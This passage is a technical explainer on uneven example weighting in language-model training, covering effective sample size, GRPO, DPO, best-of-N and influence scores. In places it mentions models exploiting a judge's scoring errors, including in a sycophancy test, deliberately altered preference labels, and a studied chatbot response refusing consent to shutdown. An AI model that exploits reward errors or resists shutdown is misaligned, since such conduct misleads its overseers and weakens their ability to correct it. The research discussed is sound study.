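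Success also varied less with temperature when the weights were normalised, staying at roughly 58% to 62% between β = 1 and β = 0.1. With raw advantages, it peaked at about 48% and fell to 37% at β = 0.1. Tang and colleagues attribute the gap to overly concentrated weights. That could explain the fall to 37%, but probably not the 46% success rate at β = 1. Returns on these tasks lie between 0 and 1, so the raw weights should have been fairly even at that temperature, unless the estimated advantages were badly off scale.

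### Drawing examples in proportion to weight

A developer can show an example to the model five times as often instead of multiplying its loss by 5. *Learning to Fold* (Larchenko, 2026) used this approach to train a garment-folding robot policy. It clipped advantages to between −2 and 2, drew video frames with probability proportional to exp(advantage), and left the loss unweighted. The update is the same on average, but the computer spends less time loading and decoding images that would barely affect it. The highest weight is e⁴, or about 55, times the lowest, so the formula above guarantees only that the ESS is at least 7% of the data.

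Drawing examples by weight also skews whatever else the model learns from the same batches. Larchenko's network also predicted whether an attempt would succeed, and training it mostly on good attempts would have made those predictions too high. He corrected this by dividing each frame's prediction losses by its sampling probability. His system won the online round of a 2026 competition against 61 other teams, with a success rate of 79.6%. He ran few controlled comparisons, though, so the win doesn't show how much the sampling contributed.

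Repeating responses in proportion to their weights can also hide how concentrated those weights are. At σ/β = 2 without a cap, the top one of the 10,000 responses typically has 3% of the weight, so it would appear about 300 times in 10,000 draws. An ESS computed from the loss weights would still be at its maximum, because every example in a batch has the same loss weight, so the developer has to compute it from the sampling probabilities.

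### When the reward is wrong

None of these methods corrects a mistaken score, and exponential weighting amplifies the error. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, points out that if the worse of two equally likely outputs scores higher by mistake, training favours it. At β = 0.05, a scoring error of 0.1 in that output's favour multiplies its odds over the other by 7.4.

Some examples therefore gain weight partly because of scoring errors. Suppose each score is the sum of true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed, with error accounting for a quarter of the variance in scores. At σ/β = 2, the weighted responses score 2 standard deviations above the mean on average, with 1.5 coming from quality and 0.5 from error. Lowering β increases both in the same proportion, so quality keeps improving.

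*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this reassuring result depends on how quickly large errors become rare. Their probability falls at least exponentially in a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal, and more slowly than any exponential in a heavy-tailed one. If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper bound, lowering β raises the average quality without limit. If errors are heavy-tailed, a model can earn an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting model and performing no better than it.

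The proof compares the reward from rare outputs with the penalty for producing them more often. Suppose a model writes outputs scoring above 1,000 once in every 1,000 responses and otherwise behaves like the starting model. Its average reward rises by about 1. If the starting model's chance of scoring above t was 1/t³, a heavy tail, it produced such outputs once in a billion responses, and the KL divergence is only about 0.013. If the chance was e⁻ᵗ, a light tail, the divergence is about 0.99. As the threshold rises and the reward gain stays at about 1, the divergence approaches zero for the heavy tail and 1 for the light tail.

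In weighted training, heavy tails make the average of exp(score/β) infinite at every temperature, so the target p* doesn't exist. In a finite sample, one response can hold most of the weight. If the 10,000 advantages followed a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom (a common heavy-tailed curve), this would usually happen even at σ/β = 1. Capping weights at 20 prevents this because it is the same as clipping advantages at β log 20, or about 3β. Kwa and colleagues agree that bounded rewards avoid the catastrophe, but warn that clipping can distort a goal that really is heavy-tailed, such as a trader's profit.

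The two reward models that they tested looked light-tailed. Starling 7B-alpha's scores for 16,000 responses written by Llama 7B-chat were roughly normal, as were the scores that a smaller reward model gave to random tokens. It was unclear whether Starling's scores for random tokens were light-tailed. The team also searched for text that Starling overrated. Producing the best example 1% of the time would raise the average reward by about 0.02 at a KL divergence of 13, a very small gain for that much divergence. A stronger search might find text that raises the reward more for the same divergence, and both results measure only the total score, not the error in it.

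Light-tailed errors don't ensure that strong selection improves quality if the errors depend on quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality is normally distributed with standard deviation 1. Responses within one standard deviation of average quality have normally distributed errors with standard deviation 2, and all others have no error. The scorer is right on average at every quality level, but the highest scores come almost entirely from responses of near-average quality with large positive errors, so strong selection doesn't improve quality. They suspect that some dependence between error and quality explains why quality fell under heavy optimisation in earlier experiments, even though reward models look light-tailed.

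A bounded score can fail too. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) analyse a judge that scores typical outputs correctly but overrates a few rare ones. Suppose the starting model writes a bad output once in 1,000 times, and the judge scores it 1 point above a good one. A model trained to the optimum would write bad outputs 5% of the time at β = 0.25 and 96% of the time at β = 0.1. Checking the judge on ordinary samples rarely catches the error, because so few of them are bad. They therefore collected human labels on outputs chosen to cover what training might make common. Correcting the judge with these labels reduced how much the trained model exploited the judge's errors, both when writing clinical notes and in a sycophancy test, whereas labels on ordinary samples did not.

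Later work on heavy tails has concentrated on remedies. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces KL with Rényi divergence, a family of measures that can penalise large increases in probability more heavily. The order-2 divergence equals −log(ESS/n) for weights computed over the whole distribution, so limiting it sets a minimum ESS. In the heavy-tailed example above, the order-2 divergence is 6.9, while KL is only 0.013. In the paper's experiments, higher-order Rényi penalties kept the reward closer to true quality than KL did. But Zhang and colleagues deliberately introduced the heavy tails or attacked the reward, so the results don't show how common the problem is in practice.

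A safe temperature therefore depends on the reward model. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), a KL penalty greatly improved training on an ordinary reward model, but results were better without the penalty when the reward model had been trained to score unfamiliar responses low.

### Signs that β is too low

The training loss may look normal when β is much too low. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) describes a sampler that weights 16 candidate texts. With badly matched candidates, the logarithms of the weights spanned about 37, while 16 candidates can cover a range of only about log 16, or 2.8. The ESS was 1 from the first block of text onwards, yet the program raised no error and logged no unusual values. With better-matched candidates, the ESS was between 39% and 64% of the maximum.

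The mean weight is a poor substitute for the effective sample size (ESS). For advantage-weighted regression, the reinforcement learning library d3rlpy reports two losses and the mean of the capped weights. In a batch of 256 responses, that mean is about 1 whether every weight is 1 or 13 responses have a weight of 20 and the rest have almost none. The ESS is 256 in the first case and about 13 in the second.

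A more useful log includes the ESS for each batch, the largest share of the batch's weight held by one response, and the standard deviation of the log weights before capping, which is σ/β. If that standard deviation is above 2, the formula for normal advantages puts the ESS below 2% of the batch. A large fraction of responses at the cap, such as the 44% in the table above, is another warning sign, but it isn't visible in the ESS after capping. The largest share should shrink as batches grow. With normal advantages and σ/β = 1, it is typically about 4% in a batch of 256 and 0.3% in a batch of 10,000. If it barely shrinks, the scores may be heavy-tailed.

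Scoring errors can't be detected from the weights, so the log should also include new human ratings of the most heavily weighted responses, from raters who haven't seen the original scores. In the example where errors made up a quarter of the variance, accurate new ratings would average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean instead of 2. If the scores keep rising as β falls but the new ratings don't, the extra weight is going to responses that were scored too high by mistake.

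## Uneven weights in reinforcement learning and preference training

The reinforcement learning and DPO used to train OLMo 3 do not use an exponential reward weight, but such methods can still weight responses very unevenly. A response's weight may depend on which version of the model wrote it, how many other responses to the same prompt succeeded, or whether the model already agrees with a preference label.

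### Responses from an older version of the model

In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses and is trained on them. If these two steps alternate, processors that have finished short responses sit idle until the longest ones are done. Asynchronous training runs both steps at once, so the responses in a batch may come from a version of the model that is several updates old.

Importance weights correct for this. Each response's weight is its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the version that wrote it. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its weight is the product of one such ratio per token. If each of 1,000 tokens has become 0.3% more likely, the response gets a weight of about 20.

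Usually some tokens become more likely and others less. Suppose the logarithms of the token ratios are independent, with standard deviation s. Over T tokens their sum has standard deviation s√T and is roughly normal, so the earlier formula for exponential weights applies with s√T in place of σ/β:

ESS/n ≈ exp(−T s²)

For a 1,000-token response, the effective sample size is 41% of the batch at s = 0.03 and 8% at s = 0.05. For a 10,000-token response, s must be below 0.0095 to keep it at 41%.

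Tokens probably don't shift independently, because an update that makes the model more cautious shifts many of them in the same direction. The spread then grows faster than √T. Real weights can also have heavier tails than the formula assumes. *TeamTR* (2026), which fine-tunes teams of language models, measured the weights that a team of three Qwen3-8B models would need to reuse old responses. After an update to one member, the ESS was 42% of the batch and the largest weight was 87. After updates to two members, the ESS was 18% and the largest weight was 312. After the single update, 2.1% of the weights were above 10, compared with about 0.2% if the log weights were normally distributed with the same ESS.

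*Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an upper bound on the ESS of n × exp(−KL), where KL is the divergence of the current model from the older one. This bound doesn't need the normal assumption. KL adds up over tokens, so an average of 0.001 per token limits the ESS to 37% of n for responses of 1,000 tokens.

Even fresh responses can have uneven weights, because the software that generates them computes slightly different probabilities from the software that trains the model. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an ESS of 55% of the batch for fresh responses in a task with tool use and responses of up to 12,288 tokens. At that maximum length, a spread of 0.007 per token would be enough to explain this ESS.

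### When the effective sample size collapses

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition maths in batches of 512, using responses the model had written up to ten updates earlier and capping each response's weight at 8. The effective sample size (ESS) declined and then collapsed. The KL divergence between the version of the model that wrote the responses and the version being trained then spiked, and accuracy fell sharply. A smaller model failed in the same way on grade-school maths.

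Their remedy multiplies the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, by the square root of the ratio of the batch's ESS share to the share for fresh responses. This follows a rule of thumb that a batch k times as large can use a learning rate √k times as large. If the ESS falls from 100% to 25% of the batch, the learning rate halves. They compute the ESS before capping, because the cap could hide how uneven the weights are. To reduce noise in the update, they also replace the ordinary average reward, used as the baseline for advantages, with one that gives more influence to responses with large weights and large gradients.

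With both changes, training on old responses reached 71.6% on a maths benchmark, compared with 72.0% for training on fresh ones, and used 31% fewer GPU hours. On the tool-use task, it reached 27.8%, compared with 26.7% for fresh responses, and used 60% fewer GPU hours. Training remained stable even with responses up to 128 updates old.

The order of events alone doesn't prove that uneven weights caused the collapse, because a model that changes quickly lowers the ESS and raises the KL divergence anyway. Adding only the learning-rate rule improved stability and accuracy, which is better evidence. But a fixed learning rate ten times lower also made training more stable at a similar ESS, although the model learned more slowly and ended less accurate. Part of the rule's benefit may therefore come from making smaller updates at the right moments.

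Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, tested when importance weights stop working. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on arithmetic puzzles for 40 steps using only responses from the initial model, and capped the token ratios at 2. Until step 11, this run differed from a run trained on fresh responses no more than two fresh-response runs differed from each other. At step 11, the ESS of the token ratios fell below one half and the models began to diverge. The normal formula had predicted that the ESS would cross one half three steps later, an error Li and colleagues attribute to a heavy tail. One half is a reasonable warning level, but results from one small model on one task aren't enough to establish a general threshold.

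### What clipping and truncation give up

Truncating the weights reduces noise but gives up part of the correction. If a response has become 50 times as likely and the cap is 8, training still underweights it by a factor of about six. Masking gives zero weight to any response beyond the threshold. When Huang and colleagues trained on grade-school maths with a lag of 12 updates, masking could discard nearly every response, whether the threshold was 2 or 8. Truncating whole-response weights at 8 delayed the collapse longer than any other masking or truncation rule they tried, but didn't reliably prevent it.

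Proximal policy optimization (PPO) instead clips each token's ratio separately, as does GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which scores each response against others to the same prompt. A token stops contributing to the gradient once its ratio exceeds 1 + ε if the response has a positive advantage, or falls below 1 − ε if the advantage is negative. Fakoor, Aubry and colleagues (2026) point out in *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* that response length alone doesn't lower the token-level ESS, because the ratios are never multiplied together. In the example with 1,000 tokens and s = 0.05, the ESS is 99.8% over tokens but 8% over whole responses, so a logged ESS is hard to interpret unless the log records which kind it is.

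Weighting each token by its own ratio introduces a bias, because that ratio doesn't reflect how much more or less likely the preceding text has become. The clip range ε also has to suit the model. On a 4-billion-parameter model, Fakoor and colleagues obtained final GRPO rewards of 0.196, 0.467 and 0.514 with ε at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, but ε made little difference on a smaller model. Their own method has no ε and instead caps every token's weight at the batch's ESS share. It also strengthens a KL penalty as that share falls.

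This method reached a reward of 0.510 on the 4-billion-parameter model. It also avoided the late collapse that occurred with GRPO when an 8-billion-parameter model generated its responses at lower numerical precision. But both methods collapsed when the 4-billion-parameter model sampled its responses with less randomness than usual. GRPO with ε = 0.6 did better than this method on all five maths benchmarks when the models could write longer answers. Each configuration ran only once, so the main demonstrated advantage is that developers don't have to tune ε.

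A gentler option is to raise every weight to a power α between 0 and 1, which multiplies the spread of the log weights by α. In *Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)*, Mohajer Hamidi, Behdin and colleagues (2026) choose the largest α that keeps the ESS of each prompt's responses above a target. If that target is one half, the example with s = 0.05 needs an α of about 0.53. The weighted responses then represent a blend of the old and current models, proportional to p_new^α × p_old^(1−α), instead of the current model alone. With responses 32 updates old, a small Qwen3 model trained this way averaged 44.4% on five maths benchmarks, compared with 42.3% for the best alternative method.

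### One success among many failures

Weights can be uneven even when every response is fresh and the software matches perfectly. GRPO computes each response's advantage as OLMo 3's training does, and then divides it by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Suppose a share p of the G responses to a prompt succeed and score 1, while the rest score 0. The average is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so the advantages are

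success: (1 − p)/√(p(1 − p)) = √((1 − p)/p)

failure: −p/√(p(1 − p)) = −√(p/(1 − p))

With one success in 16 attempts, the success gets a weight of 3.9 and each failure gets −0.26, so the success counts as much as the 15 failures combined.

To find the group's effective sample size, take each response's absolute advantage as its training weight. The weights add up to 2G√(p(1 − p)) and their squares to G, so

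ESS = 4Gp(1 − p)

The ESS is 16 when a group of 16 responses splits evenly between successes and failures, and 3.75 when only one succeeds. Sampling more responses barely helps if still only one succeeds, because the success rate p is then 1/G and the ESS is 4(1 − 1/G), which stays below 4 however large the group is.

*Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) explains that rare successes make GRPO's updates noisy because the successful side of the comparison has very few responses, often just one. A scoring error is especially harmful when successes are rare. If a judge wrongly passes one bad response and correctly fails the other 15, the bad response gets the largest weight in the group.

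Graded scores don't remove this problem. If 15 responses score 0.70 and one scores 0.71, dividing by the standard deviation still gives the top response an advantage of about 3.9. A trivial difference in scores then counts as much as the difference between success and failure. However, no response in a group of G can have an advantage above √(G − 1).

GRPO strongly corrects rare lapses in a behaviour such as refusal. If the model refuses a harmful request 15 times out of 16 and refusal earns the reward, the one compliant response gets an advantage of −3.9. If it refuses all 16 times, every advantage is zero, and the reward does nothing to stop training on other prompts from changing that refusal.

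Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't change the ESS within a group, because it multiplies every weight by the same number. It does change how much each prompt counts. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that for pass-or-fail rewards the update from one group equals

√(p(1 − p)) × (average gradient of the successes − average gradient of the failures)

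where the gradients are those of each response's log probability. Without the division, the first factor is p(1 − p). A group with one success in 16 therefore has about half the factor of an evenly split group under GRPO, but only about a quarter without the division.

They applied these formulas to 215,608 maths problems with recorded success rates for Llama 3.1 8B. With very large groups, problems the model solved less than 10% or more than 90% of the time would account for 24.7% of the total update under GRPO and 13.9% without the division. In a simulation with groups of eight, the shares were 17.0% and 14.3%, so the division matters much less at that size.

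### Groups that teach nothing

Groups whose responses all get the same score provide no gradient, so OLMo 3's training discards them. If each of G responses succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that they all succeed or all fail is p^G + (1 − p)^G. For the same maths problems, Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of groups would provide no gradient with 8 responses, 32% with 16 and 17% with 64. In their calculation, no group size brings the share below about 11%, because Llama's 64 attempts were all right or all wrong on that fraction of the problems.

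The share can be higher in actual training. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reports a GRPO run on competition maths, with groups of eight, in which 58.8% of 16,882 steps produced identical scores. The share rose from 53.6% early in the run to 61.8% late. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) puts the share at 85% at the worst point of training. All these figures are for tasks with right and wrong answers. A judge that gives graded scores should produce fewer exact ties, but GRPO magnifies the small differences between those scores.

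Developers can replace the silent groups with newly sampled ones. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, this raised success rates on the hardest prompts fastest but required 3.5 times as many responses. Choosing prompts before generating responses can require fewer responses. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models with Intrinsic Exploration*, Sun, Guo and colleagues (2025) start with prompts whose wording is predictable to the model and gradually move to less predictable ones. They also give more weight to responses the model was less certain about. On one small maths model, their method averaged 36.2% with 1.1 million generated responses, compared with 35.9% for random selection with 3 million.

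### Keeping the best of N

Best-of-N selection generates N responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Developers use it to answer users and to choose responses for fine-tuning.

Let u be the probability that a new response from the model scores below a given response. The given response wins if the other N − 1 all score lower, which happens with probability u^(N−1). It could be any of the N, so selection multiplies its probability by N × u^(N−1). With N = 16, this factor is 16 for the best possible response and about 0.0005 for a median one.

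If no scores tie, u is evenly distributed between 0 and 1. The average squared factor is then N²/(2N − 1), so reweighting ordinary responses to represent the selected ones gives

ESS/n = (2N − 1)/N²

which is about 2/N. The KL divergence is the average of log N + (N − 1) log u over the selected responses. For these, log u averages −1/N, so KL = log N − (N − 1)/N.

| N | KL divergence from the original model | ESS/n |
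|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 44% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 12% |
| 256 | 4.55 | 0.8% |

When scores are normally distributed, exponential weighting reaches a KL divergence of 4.55 at σ/β of about 3, where the formula gives an effective sample size (ESS) of 0.01%. At the same divergence, best-of-N spreads the weight more evenly because it never multiplies a sample's weight by more than N.

Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, measured this unevenness when using existing data to estimate the accuracy of best-of-N. They had 3,973 grade-school maths prompts with one rated response each, and weighted each response by its rank among 511 others. The ESS fell from 3,973 at N = 1 to about 25 at N = 256. The formula predicts 31, or about 23 after allowing for the error in estimating ranks from only 511 responses. At N = 256, the 95% confidence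 intervals from weighting alone were 63 to 74 percentage points wide, so the estimates provided almost no information about accuracy.

A developer who actually generates 256 responses to each prompt doesn't face this problem. Each of the 3,973 prompts then provides one selected response, and all can have equal weight in fine-tuning. The developer instead wastes most of the responses, discarding 99.6% of about a million. The ESS of the loss weights doesn't reflect this selection, just as it doesn't when examples are drawn in proportion to weight.

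Strong selection, like a low temperature, favours responses that the scorer overrates. When Schweisthal and colleagues chose the best of 256 responses from Qwen3.5-4B, one reward model raised accuracy by 3.1 percentage points and another lowered it by 1.5.

### Preference pairs the model still gets wrong

DPO starts from the same target as exponential weighting, p*(y) = p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z, but uses it in reverse. Solving for the reward gives

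r(y) = β log[p*(y)/p₀(y)] + β log Z

Z is the same for two responses to one prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. If A is the preferred response and B the rejected one, the current model p implies a reward gap of

m = β × (log[p(A)/p₀(A)] − log[p(B)/p₀(B)])

DPO puts this gap into the Bradley–Terry model and minimises −log σ(m). The gradient of that loss multiplies each pair's push towards A and away from B by β × (1 − σ(m)). Since β is the same for every pair, the weights differ only through 1 − σ(m), the current model's implied probability that B is the better response. The Bradley–Terry loss for reward models has the same 1 − σ(m) factor, with m as the difference between the two predicted rewards.

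At the start of training, p equals p₀, so m is zero and every pair has a factor of 0.5. Factors stay below 1, so none can more than double, and the weights become uneven mainly because the factors of learned pairs shrink. Suppose 90 of 100 pairs reach m = 4, while the other 10 move the wrong way to m = −2. The 90 learned pairs then have factors of 0.018 each, and the other 10 have factors of 0.88 each. Those 10 hold 84% of the total weight, and the ESS falls from 100 to 14.

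The most heavily weighted pairs are not always the most useful. If an annotator marked the wrong response as better, the model may learn the opposite preference from similar pairs, and the mislabelled pair will then keep a factor near 1. A deliberately altered label would have the same effect.

The gap measures change from the starting model, so its sign doesn't show which response is now more likely. If B was 1,000 times as likely as A under the starting model and training has reduced this to 100 times, m is positive even though B is still more likely, and at β = 0.1 the factor is 0.44. For this change, a higher β would make m larger and the factor smaller. A higher β can therefore make DPO's weights uneven sooner, whereas in exponential weighting a lower β concentrates the weights.

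A pair's gradient can be large even though its factor is bounded, because log probabilities add up over tokens. Two long responses can produce a much larger gradient than two short ones with the same factor. Content that the responses share shrinks the gradient. If both refuse, much of the push towards refusal cancels out, even when the pair's factor is near 1.

### What to log

All of these problems may not show up in reward and loss charts. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, recommends logging from the first step what share of groups have identical scores, because learning can stop while the charts still look normal. The other methods need their own measurements.

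| Method | Source of unevenness | What to log |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weights | Token ratios multiply over the length of a response | ESS over whole responses before capping; ESS over tokens; share of weights that the cap or clip changes |
| Group-normalised advantages | Rare successes or failures get large weights; groups with identical scores get none | Share of groups with identical scores; share with a single success or failure; score spread before division |
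| Best-of-N selection | Only the top-scoring response survives | N and its KL cost; number of responses discarded; new ratings of the selected responses |
| DPO | Learned pairs fade while wrongly ranked pairs keep their weight | ESS of 1 − σ(m); share of pairs with negative m; checked labels for the heaviest pairs |

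## Tracing a behaviour to training examples

A training weight measures how strongly an example affects the model, but not which behaviour it affects. To find the examples behind a behaviour such as refusal, researchers use data attribution, which ranks training examples by their contribution to that behaviour. Many rankings rely on influence scores, which are based on a formula from 1970s statistics that Koh and Liang applied to neural networks in 2017.

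### Deriving an influence score

Suppose training has found the parameters θ with the lowest average loss J(θ) over n examples. Now give one example, z, a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises J(θ) + ε L(z, θ), where L is the loss on z. The gradient (written ∇) is zero at a minimum, so at the new minimum

∇J(θ) + ε ∇L(z, θ) = 0

Increasing ε adds more of ∇L(z) to the left-hand side, and θ has to move until ∇J cancels it. The rate at which ∇J changes as θ moves is the curvature H, or Hessian, a table with a row and a column for every parameter. Differentiating the equation at ε = 0 gives

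H × dθ/dε + ∇L(z) = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The parameters move in a direction that lowers the loss on z. They move far in directions where J is nearly flat and very little in directions where it curves steeply, because moving far in a steeply curved direction would sharply raise the loss on the other examples.

Let f(θ) be the measured behaviour, such as the log probability of a particular refusal. By the chain rule, f changes at the rate

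influence of z on f = −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Dividing this by n predicts the effect of adding a second copy of z, and deleting z should have the opposite effect. The part ∇f · H⁻¹ is the same for every training example, so researchers can compute it once per behaviour and then need only one gradient and one multiplication per example.

### Weight share times distance

The simplest case is a model with one parameter, θ, that learns the weighted average of some numbers. Example i has the value xᵢ and the weight wᵢ, and its loss is ½wᵢ(xᵢ − θ)². The gradient of this loss is −wᵢ(xᵢ − θ), and the curvature of the total loss is W, the sum of the weights. Inverse curvature times gradient, with the minus sign, gives

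influence of example i on θ = (wᵢ/W) × (xᵢ − θ)

An example's influence is its share of the weight times the distance between its value and the average. Even an example with most of the weight has no influence if its value equals the average, because giving it more weight would not change the average.

The first section's invented refusal data follows the same formula if each refusal has value 1 and the model's original tendency to comply is treated as a single response with value 0 and weight 1. The weighted average is then the refusal rate, R/(R + 1), where R is the total weight of the refusals. The heaviest prescription refusal has 50/150 of the total weight for prescription requests, but its value is only 1/150 from the average, so its influence is about 0.2 percentage points. The only home-address refusal has half the total weight for home-address requests, and its value is 1/2 from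 the average, so its influence is 25 percentage points.

Deleting an example with weight share s changes the average by s/(1 − s) times the example's distance from that average, so the influence estimate is accurate when s is small and too low when s is large.

The influences in a weighted average always add up to zero, because the distances above and below the average cancel. A claim that some examples account for half of "the influence" can therefore only refer to part of it, usually the positive part. In the prescription data, the 100 refusals have a combined influence of +0.66 points and the one compliance has an influence of −0.66. The compliance's influence is three times the size of the heaviest refusal's, though it has only one fiftieth of the weight.

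### What the score means for a language model

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training reached it. Language models meet neither condition. Many parameter settings fit the data about equally well, and training usually stops before reaching a minimum. The loss can also curve downwards in some directions, in which case the formula would give meaningless results.

Grosse and colleagues therefore replaced H with the matrix G + λI. G is the curvature the loss would have if the model's outputs depended linearly on its parameters, and it is never negative. The damping term λI adds a little curvature in every direction, which stops the formula from predicting very large parameter changes where G is close to zero.

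As a result, the score now approximates the effect of starting from the finished model and slightly lowering the loss on z, with penalties for changing the model's outputs on the training data and for moving its parameters. This differs from deleting z, which would require a whole training run without it. Grosse and colleagues expect the score to miss cases in which training reorganises the model's internal workings.

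### EK-FAC step by step

For a model with 52 billion parameters, G would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, making it far too large to store or invert, so Grosse and colleagues approximated it with EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature).

1. Run the model on sample texts, draw tokens from its own predictions, and compute the gradients for those tokens. Multiplying every pair of entries in such a gradient and averaging over many gradients would give G.
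2. Ignore the products between different layers, so that each layer has its own, smaller table. Grosse and colleagues used only the feed-forward layers, which hold most of the parameters.
3. For a single token, the gradient for the connection from input i to output j is the activity of input i times the gradient at output j. Treat these two factors as independent. The layer's table then follows from two small ones, one for the inputs and one for the outputs. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, this replaces 16 trillion entries with 17 million.
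4. Find the directions (eigenvectors) that remove the cross terms from the two small tables, and combine them into one set of directions for the layer. Then measure the average squared gradient along each direction instead of relying on the independence assumption. This is the eigenvalue correction.
5. Compute the gradient of the behaviour f, split it into those directions, and divide each component by the measured curvature plus λ.
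6. For each training example, compute the gradient and take its dot product with the result of step 5.

The first four steps need to run only once per model. An older method, LiSSA, approximates the result of step 5 through repeated small corrections, often thousands, and must repeat them for every behaviour. In tests on models of up to 810 million parameters, EK-FAC predicted the nudge about as well as LiSSA, and both did better than a dot product of gradients that ignored curvature.

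Step 6 still takes a lot of compute, because calculating a gradient for every sequence in the pretraining data would take as much as pretraining itself. Grosse and colleagues instead scanned a sample, generally at least 10 million sequences, and compressed the results of step 5 so that they could use one scan for hundreds of behaviours. They also tried scoring only the 10,000 sequences with the most words in common with the query. This takes less compute, but it misses any influential text that makes a similar point in different words.

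### How concentrated the scores are

The behaviours in this study were whole responses, including one in which a chatbot refuses to consent to being shut down. For each response, Grosse and colleagues looked at the 500 highest scores among more than 5 million training sequences. In most cases, a power law fitted these top scores best. Under a power law, doubling the score always divides the number of sequences above it by the same factor, so extreme scores are far more common than under a bell curve. For the shutdown response and two others, the fitted curve has an infinite standard deviation, so a larger scan could keep finding scores far higher than all the earlier ones.

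On the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences held between 12% and 52% of the positive influence, depending on the response. Random noise is a better baseline for these figures than an even split, which would give the top 1% of sequences 1% of the influence. If the influence scores followed a bell curve centred on zero, the top 1% would hold 6.7% of the positive total. The responses were therefore between about 1.8 and 7.8 times as concentrated as noise. Grosse and colleagues suspect their figures understate the concentration, because noise inflates the positive total but would cancel out if the negative scores were included.

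The individual influence scores were small. A score of 1 means that one more copy of a training sequence would raise the log probability of the response by 1, making the response 2.7 times as likely. Scores above 0.1, an increase of about 10%, were rare, and no sequence scored above 1 for any of the eight responses plotted. If influences added up, raising a response's log probability by 50 would take 500 sequences with scores of 0.1. Grosse and colleagues concluded that the model had learned these responses from many examples together.

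High-ranking sequences also differed in larger models. One response rejected a deal that would trade harmlessness for helpfulness. For the 810-million-parameter model, a sequence with a score of 0.681 shared the phrase "race to the bottom" with the response but was about misinformation and parody. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top sequence scored only 0.126 but was about how to design an AI agent's objectives.

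All these scores are for pretraining data. They help explain how the model became able to give a response, but not why fine-tuning made the assistant give that response over others.

### Large gradients can imitate concentration

Without the curvature term, an influence score is the size of the behaviour's gradient times the size of the example's gradient times the cosine of the angle between them. At the same angle, an example with a gradient ten times as large gets a score ten times as large, whatever the example contains.

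Variation in gradient size alone can produce a concentrated ranking. If the angles are pure noise and the gradient sizes follow a lognormal distribution, with about two thirds of them within a factor of 2.7 of the median, the top 1% of examples hold about 20% of the positive influence, even though none of them is related to the behaviour. They would hold 6.7% if all the gradients were the same size. The 20% figure is well inside the range that Grosse and colleagues measured. Their sequences were all 512 tokens long, so differences in length can't explain their result, and dividing by the curvature should remove some of the effect of gradient size. But their percentages don't distinguish examples with large gradients from relevant examples.

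The problem is clear in *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which used influence scores to choose fine-tuning data for further training of OLMo 3 7B. One example that asked for television sitcom ideas ranked in the top 0.004% of the dataset, even though its recorded response was only a placeholder saying that the text would follow.

The usual remedy is to divide each score by the gradient sizes, which leaves only the cosine. This still left the placeholder in the top 1.7%. Wang and colleagues found that scores grow as a power of gradient size, usually not 1, so dividing by the size itself corrects too much or too little. They estimated the power for each task by fitting a line to the logarithms of score and size. Dividing by the size raised to that power moved the placeholder down to the top 24.6%.

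The practical gain from this correction was modest. Wang and colleagues continued training OLMo on the top-ranked 10% of the data and averaged its accuracy over eight benchmarks. The average rose from 39.2% before the extra training to 39.3% when they ranked the data by raw scores, 40.0% with cosines and 40.1% with their correction. Correcting for size clearly helped, but the choice between the two corrections made little difference.

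A large gradient can reflect real influence, because under plain gradient descent an example with a larger gradient moves the parameters further. But the influence formula extrapolates from an infinitesimal step, so it can overstate the effect of an odd example, whose gradient may shrink quickly once the model starts to fit it. Widely used optimisers also rescale their updates, which weakens the link between the size of the gradient and how far the parameters move.

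Cosine scores have their own bias, towards short texts. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) used normalised scores to trace facts in a model trained on Wikipedia. Of the ten highest-ranked sentences for each fact, 22% had no finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." One mention of the right name makes up much of the gradient of such a short text, and normalising raises that gradient to the same size as a long paragraph's. Cosines also don't estimate changes in log probability and can't exceed 1, so their concentration isn't comparable with the power law that Grosse and colleagues found.

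### Whether high-scoring examples are relevant

Sindlinger and colleagues also tested whether influence scores find examples known to teach a behaviour. They removed every sentence their filters identified as containing a particular grammatical construction and retrained a small model. They kept the test questions that only the original model answered correctly, because the removed sentences must have mattered for those. They then counted how many of the ten sentences with the highest influence scores for each question came from the removed set.

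The best result was 86%, for sentences such as "There are few cars." It was only 30% for reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself", and at most 35% for facts, such as which city is a country's capital. Many of the remaining sentences were still related. A sentence like "The boy hurt his knee" doesn't contain a reflexive, but it can help a model learn that the pronoun must match the boy. For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two names involved.

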